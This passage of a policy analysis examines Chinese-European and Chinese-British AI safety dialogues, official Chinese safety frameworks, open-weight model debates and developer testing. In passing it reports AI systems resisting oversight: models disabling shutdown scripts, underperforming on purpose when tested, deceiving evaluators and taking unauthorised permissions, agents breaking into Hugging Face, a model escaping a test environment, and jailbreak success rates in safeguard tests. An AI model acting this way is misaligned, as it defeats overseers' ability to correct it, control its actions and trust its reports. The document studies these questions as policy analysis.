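Some of these people took part in more than one of these contacts. Davison helped run the military talks with CISS, and Seger signed the first IDAIS statement. Sebastian Hallensleben, who signed in Venice, contributed to the Singapore paper while at the company Resaro.

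The Singapore paper covers how to assess risks, build safer systems and keep control of them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its companion report on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, compares rules in China, the EU, the United States and Singapore.

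Chinese and European researchers have an obvious reason to work together on open-weight models. Many of the leading ones come from Chinese companies, and users in Europe can remove their safeguards. The paper's contributors estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Like the IDAIS signatories in London, they recommended filtering the training data. They also wanted developers to retrain a model for harmful purposes before release, to see what it could do. The contributors included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, some of the companies that would have to take these steps. However, everyone took part as an individual, and the paper is not binding on any company or government.

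### Talks between governments

China and the United Kingdom held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. The Chinese side included officials from the internet regulator, the science and industry ministries, and the National Development and Reform Commission. An official of the commission has endorsed CnAISDA. The British side included officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute.

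China and the UK agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance and to help developing countries build up their capabilities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry did not mention frontier risk. *AI Safety in China* said the British might have raised the subject, given their past interest in it, but Britain had not published its own account when the newsletter appeared.

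A second round probably took place exactly a year later. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on Wednesday 20 May 2026 with the same chairs and the same ministries. The details are so similar that MLex may have reported the 2025 statement under the wrong date, but its report gives Jones a different job title, and 20 May 2025 was a Tuesday. No second source confirms the round. *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of talks between the two foreign ministers on 2 June, does not mention it, although Britain's Yvette Cooper listed AI at those talks among the fields for deeper cooperation.

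By July 2026 Sun was Coordinator for AI Affairs at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). British officials have therefore dealt directly with the diplomat who now coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

The EU has no equivalent dialogue devoted to AI. It discussed AI with China in the High-level Digital Dialogue, which the two sides launched in 2020. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing chaired the second round in Beijing in 2023. Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue* lists AI research and innovation as a topic alongside platform regulation, flows of industrial data and the safety of products sold online. The Commission reported on its AI Act, then still a draft, and China presented its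 own policies. The Commission also complained that European companies had difficulty accessing their industrial data in China.

No third round appears to have followed. Michelle Ng (2026) reported in *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* that the EU and China agreed on a new official channel in June 2026, with four working groups, but it is for trade and investment.

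The European Economic and Social Committee, a less powerful EU body that represents employers, workers and civil society and advises the EU's lawmakers, has kept up its contacts through a regular round table with a Chinese counterpart. The 21st session, in Hangzhou in September 2026, dealt with AI governance, according to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (王, 2026). Miao Wei, from China's national political advisory body, called for more research on AI safety risks and for police cooperation against cross-border crime involving AI. Participants also paid a lot of attention to jobs. Lu Yi, who directs a data centre for social research at Tsinghua, wanted stronger social security for people who lose work because of AI.

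### The EU AI Office and the network of safety institutes

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which makes it the obvious EU partner for Chinese institutions that work on frontier risk. But there is no record of a meeting, agreement or joint test between the office and CnAISDA, or of direct dealings between the office and Concordia AI.

The Singapore paper is the nearest thing to a contact. Its contributors include Soder, from the AI Office, and two researchers from CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA. Concordia AI's staff helped write and organise it. The list of names doesn't show whether these people spoke to each other. Soder had met Chinese experts before she joined the office. In December 2024 she took part as an AI specialist in a week of German-Chinese talks in Beijing and Shanghai, according to *Track 2 Dialogue* (2024), published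 by interface, the European think tank where she then worked.

Embassy officials attended CnAISDA's closed-door evening in Shanghai in July 2026. An EU diplomat could have been among them, but the Institute for AI International Governance did not identify the embassies. The evening was held alongside WAIC, which has become a better place for such encounters. Elmgren and colleagues describe WAIC as almost entirely domestic until 2025, when more foreigners came.

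CnAISDA is not known to belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes either. Days before CnAISDA's launch, DigiChina wrote that China was positioning it to join, but in July 2026 it still did not claim to be a member. The choice of founding members was partly political. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement and were possible members, but the American secretaries of state and commerce then announced that Kenya would take the final place.

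Membership matters mainly because of the joint tests. By July 2025 the network had run three rounds of them. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), members in the third round tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The Commission noted that small changes in test setup can greatly change the results.

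Yao wants much the same kind of work. At the Shanghai evening he said that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. The participants also discussed how countries could recognise each other's standards. The network publishes its results, so Chinese researchers can learn from them, but CnAISDA has no say in how the network's members design the tests.

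## The dispute over whether the dialogue changes anything

Supporters of these contacts point first to dangers that all governments want to avoid. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) argued that neither Britain nor China gains if AI helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, or if a model built into critical infrastructure lies to its developers. Singer considered the Venice proposals a good starting point because governments could act on them without adding to China's offensive capabilities or revealing what Western models can do. Singer was more worried about technical exchanges, because some could make Chinese AI more capable.

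The Chinese scientists can also introduce foreigners to powerful officials. In July 2025 Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that humans could lose control of AI, at a meeting with Chen Jining. Chen is the Party secretary of Shanghai and sits on the Politburo, the body of the Party's 24 most senior officials. Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised frontier risks, but the official account does not specify which risks they discussed.

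Ideas can spread without a treaty, too. Elmgren and colleagues noted that the Chinese companies' safety pledges of December 2024 closely followed those that developers from many countries had made at the Seoul AI summit. No agreement between governments required the Chinese pledges.

Critics doubt that the Chinese participants are free to act on what they sign. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, argued in 2025 that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. Others worry about what Beijing gains from the talks. A week after the Bletchley summit, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank that Beijing has sanctioned, said China uses international bodies to legitimise its way of governing AI, which puts state security above individual rights. But she was "very optimistic"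 about talks between companies and engineers. Pitchers also quoted Dragoș Tudorache, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, in *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety*. Tudorache wanted the democracies to agree among themselves before having "a proper conversation" with China about the bigger risks.

Tudorache objected only to the timing of talks with China, so the strength of his argument depends on how much time is left to prepare for the danger. There is less than there seemed to be in 2023. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch listed incidents from the summer of 2026 in which American and Chinese models had acted outside the limits of their tests. Welch expected little from that September's meeting between Xi and President Trump, but wanted the two governments to start building channels they would need later.

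### Influence in Beijing

If the dialogues shape policy, their vocabulary should appear in official texts after the scientists use it. Two terms are distinctive enough to follow. The scientists defined "red lines" in Beijing and added "early-warning thresholds" in Venice. The main official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260, a national standards committee, has issued every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator.

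The table lists the wording by date. MIRI collected the remarks by Zhang Jun and Xi, and Elmgren and colleagues quoted CnAISDA's founding document. The descriptions of the first two frameworks come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the last row comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Date | Speaker or text | Wording |
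|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN | "Risk warning and response mechanisms" |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines on self-copying, gaining power, deceiving regulators and two kinds of misuse |
| July 2024 | Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yellow warning lines and red lines |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Early-warning thresholds |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
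| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founding document | "Early warning thresholds" for catastrophic or existential risks |
| July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Red lines and early-warning indicators |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping at WAIC | "Early warning and emergency response systems" and measures against loss of control |
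| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | The same systems, and a warning about models that deceive testers |

The clearest match is between the Venice statement and CnAISDA. Yao, Xue and Fu signed the statement, and five months later CnAISDA, which they lead, used the same term for the same purpose. They almost certainly took it from Venice. The link to the Shanghai AI Laboratory is less certain. Two of its researchers signed the statement, but its director, Zhou, had proposed yellow warning lines two months earlier, so the idea may have come to Venice from Shanghai.

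The official texts describe similar dangers to the IDAIS statements but propose different remedies. Framework 3.0 describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately underperformed when they noticed a test. These concerns largely match the Beijing red lines on power and deception. But the framework's principles refer to a safety "bottom line", not to red lines, and treat "risk early warning" as part of a general monitoring system. They set no level of capability at which a developer must stop. They also make innovation the "first priority", though they ask for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

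Even a closer match would not prove that the scientists caused the change. Three months before the first IDAIS meeting, Zhang Jun gave a speech asking for risk warning mechanisms and for people to be able to "press the stop button". Framework 3.0 lists laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response in almost the same words as Xi's speech two months earlier, so its drafters probably took the phrase from him. They also had recent incidents to respond to. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu argued, a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with concerns other countries share.

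The Politburo session of April 2025 is suggestive but hard to interpret. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members on AI. Three months later he warned at WAIC that an AI in charge of its own training could become impossible for humans to predict or control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. Outsiders see only summaries of such sessions, so they don't know whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. He may also have reached his view independently of the dialogues.

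One better-documented route does involve a European. In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. They and about 40 other experts proposed cross-border early warning and emergency protocols that could suspend dangerous experiments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* said the report could shape the regulator's views, but that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. The newsletter also described an essay in which Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited leading AI scientists on superintelligence and argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend dangerous AI development. The scientists' warnings have therefore reached people who draft proposals for Chinese law, though Zhou admitted that legal scholars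 disagree on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law now.

The strongest evidence against the dialogue's influence comes from CAICT, a founding member of CnAISDA, which published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It considered the possible harm very high but unlikely in the near term, and called for long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had warned about them at CnAISDA's session four months earlier.

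CAICT made that ranking before the incidents of 2026, and the regulator has since paid more attention. In joint guidelines issued in May 2026, it listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. On 10 September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

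Observers of the 2026 WAIC still disagreed about how much had changed. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that safety still mainly meant information control, and he expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress. Both may be right, since Triolo was describing Xi's speech and Graylin was describing the regulators' everyday work.

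Testimony from the people who drafted Xi's speech or the frameworks would settle whether the dialogues influenced either text. Without it, the best sign would be an official rule containing something specific to the IDAIS plans, such as a requirement that developers stop training when a model reaches a measured level of capability.

### Whether "safety" means the same thing

Colville thinks the political sense of *anquan* comes first in China. The main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list. One of the drafting bodies helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 safety pledge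 had contributed to these standards, so Colville concluded that the companies probably understood "safety" in the pledge in the same political sense.

Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 praised government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government initiatives. Zhipu's model denied that Taiwan had democratised at all, although Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines. The test was small, and although it shows that the content rules affect what foreign users read, it does not show that the companies ignore other dangers.

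CAICT's 2025 report supports part of Colville's case. In it, CAICT acknowledged that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent.

Matt Sheehan, whom Colville had criticised by name, thinks Chinese policy now includes both concerns. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a new roadmap for Chinese standards showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Framework 3.0 fits this view, since it covers the risk that models produce illegal content and, a few lines later, the risk that they deceive their testers. Arcesati is more doubtful. She pointed out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's mention of loss of control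 was the first specific to AI that she knew of, but she did not think it proved that he shared foreign researchers' worry about systems whose goals conflict with people's.

Europeans who sign a joint statement on "AI safety" could seem to endorse censorship. They could avoid the word "safety" and name particular events instead. Graylin reported a proposal at WAIC for countries to share a list of incident types, a format for reporting them and thresholds for responding, without making their laws alike. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies, though still adversaries, agreed on how to avoid collisions. Graylin thought the easiest place to begin was misuse in cyber, biology and chemistry.

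Chinese developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before a public launch, so the filing process is a good test of which meaning of safety counts. If the regulator refused a model because it could help make a weapon or evade control, and published that reason, the refusal would show that frontier risk carries legal weight. A joint evaluation with European testers that excluded political content would also help settle the question.

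### Open-weight models

Fu and Yoshua Bengio disagreed over open-weight models on a panel in Paris in February 2025. According to a newspaper article Fu wrote later, Bengio worried that bad actors could misuse such models. She accepted the risk, but argued that openness lets people find and fix weaknesses sooner, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. She wrote that Bengio agreed that problems are easier to find in an open model.

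Each side has since gained supporting evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful. Bengio's side can point to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August it broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot had published the weights on 27 July, so anyone could already have a copy.

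In 2026 several Chinese experts took positions much closer to Bengio's. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a discussion at China's Supreme People's Court in May. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall or trace weights after release, but also regarded open models as infrastructure that bears on national sovereignty. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register basic models, submit frontier models to security assessments and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the state to forbid publishing the weights of any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is stricter than the London signatories' proposal to filter the training data.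 *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, under which developers could open a model only after credible evidence that they can contain the risks.

Framework 3.0 accepts points from both sides of the Paris argument. It notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards.

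Beijing has so far let the releases continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concluded that officials had not considered the open release of Kimi K3 or two other leading models an unacceptable risk. In July, Xi urged his WAIC audience to encourage open source and, in the same speech, warned about the speed of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Cheung and Wang attribute the policy mainly to China's shortage of computing power. Open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. A senior engineer at Zhipu also gave them a safety argument, that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. That protection will weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

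China may restrict open release for other reasons. The commerce ministry has talked with three developers, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance, about possible restrictions on top models. During these talks, officials also suggested that leaking AI technology could become a national security offence. By the end of October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open release. A decision to withhold a model's weights would therefore support Bengio's side only if officials gave misuse or loss of control as the reason. Settling whether openness helps defenders more than attackers would require a record of incidents on both sides, including attacks with modified Chinese models.

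### What developers do

Tests of the models can show whether companies act on the concerns their leaders endorse. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks misuse and loss of control separately. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had just released a new version of the platform, so changes in the tests may explain part of the rise. These trends are across leading models and do not by themselves show that Chinese developers do worse than others.

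CAICT's tests from November 2025 are older but deal directly with Chinese companies. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all of which had signed the safety pledge a year earlier. Testers checked for faulty code and asked the models to write malicious software or rewrite existing code for an attack. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 per cent of more advanced prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests for malicious rewriting. CAICT also runs the pledge, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

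The companies' own disclosures are less informative. By July 2025 five more firms had joined the pledge and CAICT had published summaries of 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any one company did. Elmgren and colleagues judged that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also uneven. At WAIC in 2026, Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as obeying rules. Several people there blamed American chip restrictions for leaving less computing power for testing. A shortage of computing power could explain some missing tests, but not a failure to publish a safety policy.

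Concordia AI reported several safety steps by Chinese developers in the autumn of 2026: a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and work at DeepSeek to stop agents from exploiting loopholes in their goals. These followed a summer of incidents and official warnings, any of which could have prompted them. If evaluators ran the same tests on each company's successive models and published the results by company, they could show whether safer products follow the pledges.
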